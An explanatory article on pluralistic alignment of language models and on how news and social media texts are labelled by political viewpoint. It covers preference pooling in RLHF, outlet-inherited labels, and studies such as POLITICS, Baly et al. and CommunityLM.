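# Representing Political Viewpoints in Language Models: Pluralistic Alignment, Subgroup Data and Evaluation

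## What does it mean for a language model to represent several political viewpoints?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer political questions from people who disagree about politics. Pluralistic alignment is the study of how a model should handle that disagreement. Alignment means making an AI system behave in line with human intentions and values. Much alignment work has fitted models to a single set of preferences, roughly those of an average person. Researchers in pluralistic alignment want models to also represent the differences between people. A viewpoint here means a position on a political question and the reasons its holders give for it.

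Representing several political viewpoints can involve different skills, and a model can have one without the others. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether fossil fuel companies should pay for a portion of the damage that global warming does to local communities. The chatbot could set out the competing views, argue for whichever side the user names, or say yes about as often as voters do. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026) reports that 59% of registered voters in the United States supported making the companies pay, in an April 2026 survey by the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication. Support was 89% among liberal Democrats, 72% among moderate or conservative Democrats, 52% among liberal or moderate Republicans and 25% among conservative Republicans.

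### Base models and post-training

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole reply y to a prompt x, written π(y | x), is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The model therefore has a distribution over answers to the damages question rather than a single stored answer, and the same prompt sent a hundred times may produce seventy replies in favour and thirty against.

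A base model is the product of the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The training penalty, called cross-entropy, is larger the less probability the model gave to the text that came next. The average penalty is lowest when the model gives each continuation the probability with which it occurs. If 70% of the people who answered some question online wrote "yes", the best prediction is "yes" with probability 0.7. *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), the paper that gave the field its usual vocabulary, argues on these grounds that plain text prediction may teach a model how opinion divides in a population. It adds that overfitting, and hints in the text about what the writer will say next, complicate this argument. The population is also whoever wrote the training text, which differs greatly from a sample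 of voters.

Base models are awkward to use because they may respond to a question with more questions. Developers therefore add post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant. They first train the model on example instructions with good replies. Then they use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Paid annotators or users compare pairs of replies, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to score replies as those people would. They then adjust the language model until its replies score higher.

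### Why pooled preferences push towards one answer

A reward model is trained on data that records which reply won each comparison but not who chose it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this missing information "hidden context" and illustrates it with an imaginary chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on all users' pooled feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less. Most users benefit slightly, but poorer students lose information they need to see how they could afford college.

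The usual way to fit a reward model assumes that people prefer reply a to reply b with probability e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)), where u is the score. If 60% of annotators prefer a reply in favour of making the companies pay and 40% prefer one against, the best fit gives the favourable reply a score higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Nobody can tell from these scores that there are two camps, because a population of identical people who each choose the favourable reply 60% of the time would produce the same scores.

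Reinforcement learning then acts on the gap. Developers commonly restrain it with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), a paper about a different use of the same mathematics, gives the distribution that results:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/τ) / Z

Here π₀(y) is the starting model's probability for reply y, r(y) is the reward, τ is the strength of the penalty, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the starting model also splits 60 to 40, matching the annotators exactly. With τ = 1, the share of favourable replies rises to 69%. With a weaker penalty, τ = 0.1, it rises to 99%, and with no penalty it reaches 100%. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) calls this concentration on a few high-reward replies by its common name, mode collapse. The 2025 paper also proves that, with the penalty in place,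 every reply the starting model could give keeps a probability above zero. This does little to protect minority political opinions, since at τ = 0.1 opponents cast 40% of the votes but only about 1% of the replies take their side.

When there are three or more replies, the winner may not be the majority's favourite. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that pooled preference learning ranks replies by their Borda count, the average probability that a reply beats each of the others. Suppose 60% of annotators like "make the companies pay" best, "tax future emissions instead" second and "do neither" last, while the other 40% like the tax best, then doing neither, then making the companies pay. The first reply beats each rival 60% of the time. The tax reply beats the first only 40% of the time but beats "do neither" every time, so it gets the top score, with an average of 70%. *Open Problems in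 Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists as a known failing of Borda voting that it can pass over an option that would win every head-to-head contest. Other voting rules have different failings. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that no method of pooling conflicting preferences is neutral about values, although it concedes that Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, the best known in this area, does not apply directly to RLHF. Some training methods keep the groups' preferences separate instead.

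The one favoured reply could still contain several viewpoints. If annotators on both sides like a reply that explains both sides, training will push the model towards that reply, and it will then say nearly the same balanced thing every time. Lake, Choi and Durrett's *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) interprets the effect of post-training on Llama 2, an open model from 2023, in roughly this way. Post-training can therefore make a model's replies more alike while adding to the range of views within each one. Whether that counts as a loss of pluralism depends on which kind of pluralism is meant.

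### Three kinds of pluralism

Under **Overton pluralism**, a model gives one answer that presents the range of reasonable viewpoints. The term is named after Joseph P. Overton, an executive at the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a free-market think tank in Michigan. In the mid-1990s he wanted to explain to potential donors how a think tank can influence legislation without voting on it. According to the Mackinac Center (2025), he argued that politicians can safely champion only policies within a "window" of wide social acceptance, and that research and persuasion can move the window. The think tank gives the example of drunk driving, which American society treated leniently a few decades ago. Today, a politician who proposed weaker penalties for it would be very unpopular. After Overton died in 2003, his colleagues named the window after him.

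Sorensen and colleagues borrowed the image and changed its content. Their window holds answers to a question, and what admits an answer is evidence or public support, whatever a politician could afford to say. They call an answer correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would agree with it. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree". Writing R for the set of question-and-answer pairs that meet the second standard, the Overton window for a question x is

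W(x) = { y : (x, y) ∈ R }

and a model M is Overton-pluralistic if M(x) = W(x). The equals sign makes two demands: the model must leave out no reasonable answer and must add no unreasonable one.

On the damages question, an Overton-pluralistic reply would report that supporters think those who profited from the fuel should bear its costs. It would add that some opponents think the companies sold a lawful product that everybody used, while others expect households to end up paying through higher prices. It would probably also mention people who prefer a carbon tax on future emissions to a bill for past ones. Such a reply risks false balance if it draws the Overton window too wide and presents a weak claim as equal to a strong one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has. People also disagree about who should decide which answers are reasonable.

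**Steerable pluralism** requires a model to faithfully take on a viewpoint or group perspective when someone requests it. Formally, given a question x and an attribute a from a set A of values, schools of thought or groups of people, the model's reply M(x, a) must be consistent with a or follow from it. For example, a model asked to apply the principle that polluters pay should argue for charging the companies that pollute, and a model asked for a libertarian case against such charges should give one that libertarians would recognise.

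A principle may allow only one faithful answer to a question, but a group rarely does, because its members often disagree. A model that always answers "no" in the role of a conservative Republican agrees with most conservative Republicans but leaves out the quarter who say yes. Sorensen and colleagues wrote that when the attribute a model adopts is a population, disagreement may remain within it and another test may be needed. They also warned that broad attributes invite stereotypes, and that somebody must decide which attributes a model should refuse to adopt.

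**Distributional pluralism** asks that a model give each answer as often as a stated population does. For a population G the condition is

P_M(y | x) = P_G(y | x) for every answer y,

where the left side is the model's probability of giving answer y to question x and the right side is the share of G that gives it. Matched to the registered voters of April 2026, a model would support charging the companies in about 59 replies out of 100. Variety alone is not enough. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, a later paper with the same first author, separate covering the valid answers from matching a distribution, because only the second comes with target probabilities. A model that says yes 90 times and no 10 times has covered both positions and still misses the voters by 31 points.

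The 2024 paper acknowledges a problem with this third kind. The model will often express a harmful opinion if many people hold it, unless the developer adds some limit of reasonableness. Somebody also has to choose which population the model should represent. That choice is usually clear for a survey simulation, but far from clear for a general assistant with users all over the world.

Three imaginary chatbots show how far apart the tests lie. Call them the essayist, the advocate and the sampler.

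- The essayist answers the damages question with the same fair account of every reasonable view, each time. That is Overton pluralism. Told to argue as a committed supporter, it produces the same essay, so it is not steerable. Made to choose between yes and no, it always chooses no, so it does not match the voters either.
- The advocate argues well for any side on request, and is steerable. With no side named it argues for charging the companies in every conversation, so its users never learn that an opposing case exists, and its share of favourable replies is 100% where the voters' is 59%.
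- The sampler argues for the charge in 59 conversations out of 100 and against it in the rest, and matches the voters. Any one user hears one side. If that user asks for the outlook of a liberal Democrat, the odds stay at 59%.

The formal definition of Overton pluralism also allows a set of replies to cover the window together, so a hundred of the sampler's replies might meet the definition. But hardly anybody asks a chatbot the same question a hundred times, and a viewpoint that is reasonable but rare would be missing from most conversations.

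In the 2024 paper, Sorensen and colleagues accept that one model may be unable to satisfy all three definitions. They consider Overton pluralism suited to advice and deliberation, steerable pluralism to customised tools such as writing assistants, and distributional pluralism to simulated surveys and populations. That seems right, so readers learn very little from a claim that a model is "pluralistic" without saying which kind of pluralism is meant.

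### Whose judgments define success

A claim that a language model is pluralistic is incomplete without both the kind of pluralism and the people involved. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a review of 70 works up to October 2026, therefore describe every such claim by its objective (Overton, steerable or distributional) and its human reference, meaning the people whose judgments define success. The reference may be an aggregate population, a country or region that researchers compare with others, or a subgroup such as the supporters of one party. Wu and Bodhwani treat fitting a model to a single user as a neighbouring problem, since predicting one person's preferences does not show that a model represents disagreement among many.

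The two choices are independent. A researcher can test whether a model gives American voters' answers in the right proportions, or whether it covers the range of views among conservative Republicans. The second test makes sense because a quarter of conservative Republicans disagree with the majority on the damages question.

Small changes in the reference also change the target. The 59% figure comes from registered voters who answered one particular wording in April 2026. When the Pew Research Center (2023) asked US adults about taxing corporations on their carbon emissions, 70% were in favour. The surveys differ in population, year and policy, so reproducing one figure is not evidence that a model can reproduce the other.

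Averages cause most of the trouble. If the groups do not overlap and together make up the whole population, the national distribution is a weighted sum of the group distributions:

P_H(y | x) = Σ_g w_g · P_H(y | x, g)

where w_g is group g's share of the population and H stands for the humans whom researchers surveyed. Many different sets of group answers produce the same sum. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical case with two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups, giving 20% and 80%, still arrives at the correct national figure of 50%. It has the country right and both halves of it backwards.

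### What makes a model subgroup-aware

Modelling is subgroup-aware when its target is the answers that members of each group actually gave. Two substitutes for these answers are easier to obtain, but neither is a correct target.

A model that predicts the national average, 59% support for the damages charge, whichever group the user names is exactly right about voters as a whole. But its prediction is 30 points too low for liberal Democrats and 34 points too high for conservative Republicans. This error is usually called flattening, which means making groups, or the members of one group, look more alike than they are.

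The other substitute is the stereotype. A model may portray every Democrat as in favour of a policy and every Republican as against it. This is caricature, which exaggerates a real difference beyond what the groups' members report. Caricature is easiest to spot where the groups agree. In the same Yale and George Mason survey, 95% of liberal Democrats, 94% of other Democrats and 85% of both Republican groups supported federal funding to help farmers store more carbon in the soil. If a model portrays the parties as opposed on this policy, it has invented the conflict. Wu and Bodhwani make the general point that group labels are useful for defining whom to ask, but don't justify assuming that everyone with the same label holds one standard opinion.

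Being subgroup-aware also requires more data. The four party groups total 930 registered voters, and dividing each again by age or religion would leave few people in many of the cells. A smaller group's true share is less certain, which makes it easier to mistake chance for a difference of opinion.

Defining such groups requires distinguishing four terms that people confuse in everyday speech. A *viewpoint* is a position on one question, including the reasons for it. An *ideology*, such as liberalism or conservatism, is a broader outlook that connects positions on many questions. A *party* is an organisation that people vote for or identify with. A *demographic group* is a set of people who share a trait such as age, sex or religion, but membership does not imply any particular opinion.

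The climate survey shows what is lost when one of these is substituted for another. Party alone would group all Republicans together, yet on the damages question liberal and moderate Republicans differ from conservative Republicans by 27 points and from moderate and conservative Democrats by only 20. Ideology alone would also mislead, since both parties include people who call themselves moderates, and the meaning of "moderate" varies from country to country. Groups can also share a position without sharing a viewpoint, so a model could report every group's position correctly and still attribute one group's reasons to another. Asked for their single most important reason to move to clean energy, liberal Democrats most often chose reducing global warming, moderate and conservative Democrats a better life for their children and grandchildren, and liberal and moderate Republicans protecting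 God's creation.

### Describing an opinion and endorsing it

"A quarter of conservative Republicans support charging the companies" is a statement about people that anyone can check against the survey. "The companies should pay" is a political position. A sentence that a model writes in a role falls between the two, such as "As a conservative, I think this charge punishes firms for selling what everyone wanted to buy." It is worded as an endorsement, but when a user has asked for the role, its purpose is to describe a position.

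An Overton-pluralistic answer only has to describe each view and attribute it to the people who hold it, without taking a side. A model that declines to give its own opinion can still easily meet this standard. Steerable pluralism usually requires the model to write as someone who holds a given view, and a reader who sees the text without the instruction that produced it could mistake it for the model's own advice.

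The distinction between simulating a survey and assisting a user matters most for distributional pluralism. In a simulated survey, each yes or no stands for an imaginary respondent. An assistant that did the same would advise one citizen that the companies should pay and the next that they should not, at random. It could convey the same information by telling both that 59% of voters are in favour. Wu and Bodhwani warn against treating the answers a model gives over many samples as interchangeable with the percentages it states when asked. A model may state a group's split correctly and still fail to reproduce it when answering as a member of that group.

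## How are news articles labelled by political viewpoint?

Researchers who want a model to adopt or recognise a political viewpoint need many texts whose viewpoint they know. News is an obvious source because outlets publish millions of political articles and many outlets have a well-known leaning. Most of these articles inherit their label from the outlet. Somebody rated the outlet as left, centre or right, and the makers of a dataset applied that rating to everything it published. Hardly any articles have a label that somebody chose after reading them. Social media posts usually inherit their labels from an author or a community. Inherited labels take little work to produce, but they can make a classifier seem far better at recognising political viewpoints than it is.

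### Building a labelled dataset

*POLITICS* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduces BIGNEWS, a collection of 3,689,229 articles about US politics from 11 American outlets. *The POLUSA Dataset* (Gebhard and Hamborg, 2020) presents a collection of about 0.9 million articles from 18 outlets.

The first step is to choose outlets. Liu and colleagues looked for popular ones across the spectrum, from Daily Kos to Breitbart, and selected five on the left, three in the centre and three on the right. Gebhard and Hamborg wanted their dataset, POLUSA, to reflect the news an average American reader sees, so they tried to base each outlet's share of it on web traffic.

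Both teams then collected pages from public web archives. BIGNEWS covers January 2000 to June 2021, and POLUSA covers January 2017 to August 2019. The teams removed photo galleries, video pages and slightly revised copies of the same article, all of which are common in such archives.

The next step is to filter out articles that aren't about politics. Web addresses help, since a page under "/politics/" is probably political and a page under "/sports/" probably isn't. Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on pages with addresses like these, then used it to sort the rest. It was right on 88% of the 888 pages they had labelled by hand. If the filter mistakenly keeps a recipe from a left-rated outlet, the recipe is labelled "left". Volf and Simko (2025), in *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts*, examined a news dataset in which every text had a political label. The best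 politics detector they could find recognised only 33% of the texts as political, and most of the examples they read from the remainder had nothing to do with politics.

In BIGNEWS, each article takes the political label of its outlet. For POLUSA, Gebhard and Hamborg also labelled outlets, but they combined eight measures, including the outlets' own declarations, content analyses by social scientists and data on audiences. They left the leaning of five outlets undefined because the measures agreed too little. These outlets supply 26% of the articles and include CNN, which BIGNEWS labels as left. The only outlets on the right in POLUSA are Fox News and Breitbart, so a classifier trained on it could easily learn to recognise the habits of those two newsrooms rather than conservatism.

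Researchers then try to remove traces of the outlet from each article. Liu and colleagues replaced outlets' names with a placeholder. They also listed sentences that appeared more than 100 times in one outlet, such as notes about the author, and cut opening and closing paragraphs that contained them. This cleaning does not remove an outlet's house style or the subjects it covers most often.

The two teams then balanced their datasets in different ways. Liu and colleagues made a smaller version of BIGNEWS with about 780,000 articles from each side. Gebhard and Hamborg evened out the number of articles per month and cut articles from four outlets that had too many for their popularity, which left 31% of POLUSA on the left, 27% in the centre and 16% on the right. Equal numbers from each side work well for training a classifier, but a study of what people read needs a dataset more like POLUSA.

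The last step is to divide the articles into a training set and a test set. Researchers can do this at random, or they can keep all of an outlet's articles in the same set. This choice can cut the measured accuracy by more than half.

### Outlet ratings and article ratings

The most common source of inherited labels is AllSides, an American organisation that has rated more than 2,400 news sources. AllSides gives an outlet or writer one of five ratings, from Left to Right, and a number from −6 to +6. Some ratings come from panels of six to nine reviewers with different politics. Others come from blind surveys, in which ordinary Americans rate an outlet's articles and headlines without knowing who published them. One such survey, in May 2026, had 643 respondents and covered five outlets. The Free Press scored 0.07, almost exactly the centre (AllSides, 2026).

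These are sensible ways to rate an outlet. AllSides warns on its overview page, *Media Bias*, that a Center outlet may run biased articles. Yet in its audit of the news app NewsBreak, AllSides (2025) counted any article from the Wall Street Journal's news pages as Center, regardless of its content.

Ad Fontes Media, a company known for its Media Bias Chart, rates individual articles using a procedure described in *Content Analysis Methodology Paper* (Otero, Heldebrandt and colleagues, 2026). Three analysts, one each from the left, centre and right, read an article and score it between −42 (left) and +42 (right). They consider the positions it advocates, its language, and what it includes or leaves out. If the three scores are within eight points of one another, their average becomes the article's score. Otherwise the analysts discuss the article, and if they still disagree, it goes to a second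 panel.

Ad Fontes had rated about 94,600 articles and episodes this way by July 2026. BIGNEWS is nearly 40 times as large, which explains why dataset makers settle for outlet ratings. An outlet's overall Ad Fontes score is also a poor guide to its typical article, because analysts pick prominent articles and the formula gives extra weight to strongly biased ones. An outlet with a neutral news desk and a strongly biased opinion page will therefore score closer to the opinion page.

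An outlet's rating is a limited guide to the slant of a single article. The best evidence is in *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media* (Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues, 2026), which uses about a million articles that some 100 American outlets published in 2019. Two experts independently rated a random sample on a seven-point scale, seeing only the title and text. After a correction for disagreement between the experts, about 70% of the variance in slant was between articles from the same outlet and about 30% was between outlets. The team also trained a model on the experts' ratings and applied it to the whole collection. The New York Times was on average clearly to the left of Fox News, but at least half of the articles at each outlet were neutral or leaned against its usual direction.

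This is hard to reconcile with a figure that researchers often use to defend labelling articles with their outlet's rating. *We Can Detect Your Bias* (Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues, 2020) uses 34,737 articles from AllSides, covering 73 outlets and 109 topics, and describes their labels as judgements of individual articles. Only 1,080 of the labels (3.11%) differed from the outlet's rating. Volf and Simko concluded that copying an outlet's rating introduces an acceptable amount of error. It is more likely that most of the labels were outlet ratings to begin with, and that many of the exceptions come from the separate ratings AllSides gives to some writers and opinion sections. Liu and colleagues, who gathered their own articles from AllSides, say they used the outlet's rating as the article's.

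### What inherited labels do to training and measured accuracy

Suppose a left-rated outlet publishes 1,000 political articles, of which 700 lean left and 300 are neutral. If each article inherits the outlet's rating, all 1,000 are labelled left.

When articles are labelled by outlet, a worse classifier can score higher than a better one. A classifier that only recognises the outlet and answers "left" every time has a measured accuracy of 100%, although it is right about only 70% of the articles. One that judges every article correctly has a measured accuracy of 70%, because its 300 correct answers of "centre" don't match the labels.

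Training also pushes a model towards recognising outlets by their style, because it rewards whatever reduces the error. Adding a right-rated outlet with 700 right-leaning articles and 300 neutral ones gives a training set with 600 neutral reports, half mislabelled as left and half as right. If these reports are politically alike, a model that uses only political content has to guess their labels, and gets about 85% of the 2,000 labels right. A model that also uses each outlet's style can get all of them right. Random labelling mistakes would largely cancel out over thousands of articles, but these don't, because they follow the outlet, which the model can detect.

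Testing on a new outlet shows that the first classifier relied on outlet style, because it has never seen the new outlet's style and can't use it to predict the label. The perfect reader still judges every article correctly, but scores only 70% if the new outlet has the same mix of articles and they also inherit the outlet's label. Holding out outlets therefore reveals the shortcut but doesn't correct the labels. Assuming that 30% of labels are wrong is mild, given what Braghieri and colleagues found at the New York Times and Fox News.

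### Recognising the outlet instead of the viewpoint

Baly and colleagues ran the experiment that made this problem well known. Their test set had 100 articles from each of 12 outlets. They trained BERT, a text model from 2018, once with other articles from those outlets and once without any.

| What the classifier had | Accuracy on the same 1,200 articles |
|---|---|
| Article text, test outlets also in training | 79.8% |
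| Article text, test outlets held out | 36.8% |
| Held out, with a penalty for recognising outlets | 46.2% |
| Held out, with training on triplets | 51.4% |
| Held out, followers' Twitter profiles and no article | 62.7% |
| Held out, triplets and Twitter profiles together | 72.0% |
| No information, always the commonest label | 41.7% |

BERT did worse at predicting the political viewpoint of articles from outlets it had not seen in training than a program that gives the same answer every time. Baly and colleagues also trained BERT to identify which of 73 outlets an article came from. It was right 80.1% of the time even though they had removed the names of authors and outlets, so deleting names is clearly not enough to hide an article's source.

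They then tried two remedies. In the first, a second classifier tries to identify the outlet from BERT's internal representation of an article, and training penalises BERT whenever it succeeds. The other remedy uses triplets. Each has an anchor article a, a positive example p with the same leaning from a different outlet, and a negative example n with a different leaning from the same outlet. Training minimises

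max( D(a, p) − D(a, n) + ε, 0 )

where D is the distance between two articles' representations and ε is a margin. The loss reaches zero once the anchor is closer to p than to n by at least ε, so the model has to group articles by leaning across outlets. This was the better remedy, but it has a weakness. Two articles from one outlet can have different labels only if at least one of them departs from the outlet's own. The 35,017 triplets therefore all depend on a pool of at most 1,080 unusual articles.

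The 72% in the table is also hard to interpret, because the researchers gave the classifier a summary of how the outlet's followers describe themselves on Twitter. That summary alone scored 62.7%, without the article's text. It helps the classifier guess the outlet's rating, which most of the labels match, so the gain from adding the summary does not show that the model got better at finding viewpoints in text. With only 12 test outlets, one outlet can also change the result by up to eight points.

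Baly and colleagues describe similar evidence from a 2019 competition on detecting extremely partisan news. The organisers supplied 754,000 articles with inherited labels and 1,273 labelled by hand. The leading teams all got their best results by training on only the hand-labelled articles.

### Comparing reports of the same story

Another way to isolate viewpoint is to compare articles about the same event. When Donald Trump caught COVID-19 in 2020, Daily Kos accused him of lying about his test, while Breitbart and the Washington Times led with his thanks to supporters and his remark that he was doing well. The outlets differed in what they chose to report, which is easier to see with the articles side by side.

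Liu and colleagues therefore grouped the articles in the balanced version of BIGNEWS by story. For each article, they looked for the closest match in every other outlet, published within three days before or after it. They weighted the similarity score 40% on shared vocabulary and 60% on shared names of people, places and organisations. This produced 1,060,512 clusters with an average of 4.29 articles each. That adds up to more articles than the balanced set contains, so many articles belong to several clusters.

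POLITICS was trained on the clusters, starting from an existing text model called RoBERTa. One training objective draws together the model's representations of reports on a story by outlets with the same leaning and pushes apart those by outlets on opposite sides. A second objective uses articles from the same outlet about other stories as negative examples, so that the outlet's style is no longer a useful clue. Both objectives still rely on labels that articles inherit from their outlets, so a neutral report in the Washington Times counts as a right-wing account of the event.

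Across 11 tests of recognising ideology or attitudes to a target, POLITICS had an average F1 score of 67.7, against 64.1 for RoBERTa. F1 has a maximum of 100 and falls when a classifier misses members of a class or includes texts that don't belong. On the AllSides articles, the two models scored almost the same, at 74.9 and 74.8. A variant trained to predict the outlet's leaning directly scored almost five points higher on these articles but did worse on average at recognising attitudes. Each AllSides article took its outlet's label, and the training and test articles were split by date rather than by outlet, so recognising the outlet would have helped a classifier predict the label.

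### Testing across datasets

Volf and Simko tested whether classifiers work on texts from outside the datasets they were trained on. They merged 12 public datasets of news, tweets, party platforms, podcast descriptions and statements written by GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Two of the datasets shared 5,132 articles, 80% of the smaller set, and both overlapped with the dataset of Baly and colleagues. A classifier trained on one of these and tested on another would be tested partly on its own training examples.

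When trained on a single dataset with left, centre and right labels, the POLITICS model had an average F1 of 81.1 on new texts from that dataset and 46.4 on the other datasets. Guessing among three classes gives about 33. Diverse training helped, and after tuning and training on all but one of ten datasets, the model averaged 84.9 on the kinds of text in its training data and 64.1 on the kind left out.

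The 64.1 average somewhat overstates performance on new datasets. Half of the ten datasets have no centre class, which makes them easier, and the average on the other five was only about 54. POLITICS was also originally trained on the BIGNEWS articles, so that dataset was not new to it. A new dataset may also contain familiar outlets, since most of the news datasets take their labels from AllSides. Volf and Simko acknowledge that they have not ruled out that their final models rely on the habits of particular outlets.

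### Labels written by language models

A language model can label every article for far less than a panel of analysts would cost. *Whose Side Are You On?* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and Chhabra, 2025) tested how well GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, does this. Given only an article's title, GPT-4o matched 69% of the labels based on Ad Fontes scores and 50% of those in the AllSides set of Baly and colleagues. When it also had the outlet's name and 12 labelled examples, it matched 87% in both sets.

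On the AllSides set, that jump is little evidence that the publisher's name helps GPT-4o interpret an article, because the labels are mostly outlet ratings and GPT-4o can reproduce how people see the big outlets. The 18-point rise on the Ad Fontes articles is better evidence, since analysts had rated the articles themselves. A headline gives the model little text to judge, so the publisher's name does help.

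Information about the source can also override the text. GPT-4o labelled the YouTube title "Haberman says Trump has been diminished but isn't dead politically" neutral on its own, but liberal when given CNN as the source. It changed its label for "Democrats introduce bill to block Trump from holding office" from liberal to conservative when given Newsmax as the source. Haroon and colleagues considered the second change correct because it fitted the content of the video. But GPT-4o also gave political labels to non-political titles when given the channel, which in effect assigns each item the label of its source.

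Braghieri and colleagues masked the outlet's name and trained Gemma 3, an open model from Google DeepMind, on 3,033 articles that their two experts had rated. This raised the rank correlation between the model's ratings and the experts' from 0.50 to 0.71 on articles not used in training. The trained model differed less from each expert, on average, than the experts differed from each other. The experts' own ratings initially had a correlation of only 0.56. This rose to 0.72 after a third reader replaced one of the ratings wherever the two disagreed about direction. Both experts considered themselves weakly liberal, and a model trained on their ratings will copy any blind spot they share. However, the model's scores correlated at 0.83 with those of the politically balanced panels at Ad Fontes, which is reassuring.

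Ad Fontes's own model rates about 150,000 articles a day. Otero and colleagues put its average error at about four points on an 84-point scale, compared with a standard deviation of about three between human analysts. Much factual reporting scores near zero, so the low average could hide larger errors on the partisan articles that matter most here.

Labels are even less trustworthy when a model also writes the text. Volf and Simko's collection included a set of statements that GPT-4 had been asked to write as left or right. BERT trained on these scored 99 on other statements from the same set but 54 on everything else, where guessing between two sides would score about 50. Learning to tell GPT-4's left and right statements apart barely helped it classify texts written by people.

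### What left, centre and right leave out

Even an accurate label on this scale leaves out much of a viewpoint. One columnist may favour a carbon tax because it interferes less with markets than regulation does, and another because polluters owe something to the poor. Labelling both "left" hides their different reasons, while labelling the first "right" and the second "left" hides that they agree on the tax. A single scale also merges economic and social questions, so an article that sides with the left on wages and the right on immigration doesn't fit anywhere on it. Volf and Simko suggest a "mixed" class for such texts. To combine their datasets, however, they had to reduce some five-point labels to three, which grouped moderates with extremists.

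Centre is the least informative label. Otero and colleagues list four reasons an article may receive it: the article takes a centrist position, sets strong arguments from both sides against each other, reports facts plainly, or has no political content. An article that presents strong arguments from both sides is valuable for training a model to present the range of reasonable views, but it gets the same score as an article with no political content, which is useless for that purpose.

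The scale depends on the country too. All of Volf and Simko's datasets are in English and about the United States. Since March 2025, Ad Fontes has rated foreign outlets that cover domestic affairs against their own country's political spectrum. A German article and an American one can therefore both score −10 without favouring similar policies.

An article's label also depends on when it is rated. Ad Fontes draws one of its lines at the current positions of the median leaders of the two main American parties, so the same article would get a different score as the parties move. The company has begun to retire ratings more than five years old. BIGNEWS uses a single label per outlet for as much as 21 years of articles, so a report from 2001 carries a rating given to its publisher many years later.

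## How are social media posts labelled by political viewpoint?

Social media posts rarely come from outlets with a political rating, so researchers label them in other ways. They may use the accounts the author follows, the author's profile, the community where the post appeared or, if the author is a politician, their party. With these methods, a post inherits its label from its author or community, so a post about football gets the same label as one about politics. Researchers can also have people read the post, but they often ask these readers to guess the author's politics instead of judging the text.

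### Whom a user follows

Researchers can label an account by taking a list of politicians with known parties and counting how many from each side the account follows. This works because people mostly follow their own side. Wojcieszak, Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Most users do not follow political elites on Twitter*, studied a random sample of 1.5 million users from 2016 to 2019. According to a summary from UC Davis, Wojcieszak's university, about 90% of the politicians, pundits and news media that these users followed were on their own side. But about 60% of the sample followed no such accounts, so this method cannot label them.

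Following someone is a sign of attention and usually, but not always, of agreement. Journalists follow politicians for work, and opponents follow them to argue. Researchers can reduce the resulting labelling errors by excluding users who follow anyone on the other side, but this also removes people who like to hear from both sides, many of whom may be moderates.

### CommunityLM

*COMMUNITYLM* (Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues, 2022) is an early example of training language models on posts labelled by which accounts the user follows. It tested whether a model trained on one party's tweets would express that party's opinions.

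One study started with 1,074,650 active Twitter users in the United States and a list of 473 Democratic and 457 Republican politicians, expanded from a list in *Analyzing Polarization in Social Media* (2019). It labelled users Democratic-leaning if, in February 2022, they followed at least six of the Democrats and none of the Republicans, and Republican-leaning if they followed at least two of the Republicans and none of the Democrats. This gave 182,788 Democratic-leaning and 72,186 Republican-leaning accounts, and left about three-quarters of the users unlabelled.

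Jiang and colleagues set the thresholds unequally to match what they took to be the party balance on Twitter, 69% Democratic to 26% Republican, citing Pew Research Center's *Differences in How Democrats and Republicans Behave on Twitter* (2020). In that report, however, 69% is the Democratic share of the small minority of users who write most of the tweets, so the thresholds reflect the politics of the heaviest posters.

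The researchers then collected these users' tweets from January 2019 to 10 April 2020 and dropped the very short ones. They had more Democratic than Republican tweets, so they sampled 4,759,441 from each side. That averages about 26 tweets per Democratic account and 66 per Republican account, so the Republican text comes from fewer people.

They trained one copy of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on each side's tweets. They compared the models' predictions with a survey by the American National Election Studies (ANES), an academic project that surveys American voters. Between 10 and 18 April 2020, 3,080 adults rated 16 public figures and 14 groups from 0 to 100 for the survey. Each model completed a prompt such as "Joe Biden is the" 1,000 times, and a separate program scored every completion as negative (−1), neutral (0) or positive (+1). If the Democratic model had the higher average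 score, they predicted that Democrats liked Biden more than Republicans did.

| Method | Correct predictions for the 30 people and groups |
|---|---|
| Always answering "Democrats" | 70.0% |
| One GPT-2 trained on both sides' tweets | 55.3% |
| GPT-3 Curie, told to answer as a Democrat or Republican | 93.3% |
| Average sentiment of real tweets that mention the name | 93.3% |
| CommunityLM, one GPT-2 per side | 97.3% |

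The language models' results are for the best of four prompt wordings. CommunityLM's 97.3%, an average over five runs, is about 29 of the 30 items. Searching the tweets for a name and averaging the sentiment of the matches got 28, so training the models gained about one item. With the other three wordings, CommunityLM's accuracy ranged from 85% to 96%, and Jiang and colleagues had no separate set of questions for choosing the best wording. They found that, with that wording, 65% of the Republican model's completions and 70% of the Democratic model's already appeared in the training tweets, which may explain why a simple search did almost as well.

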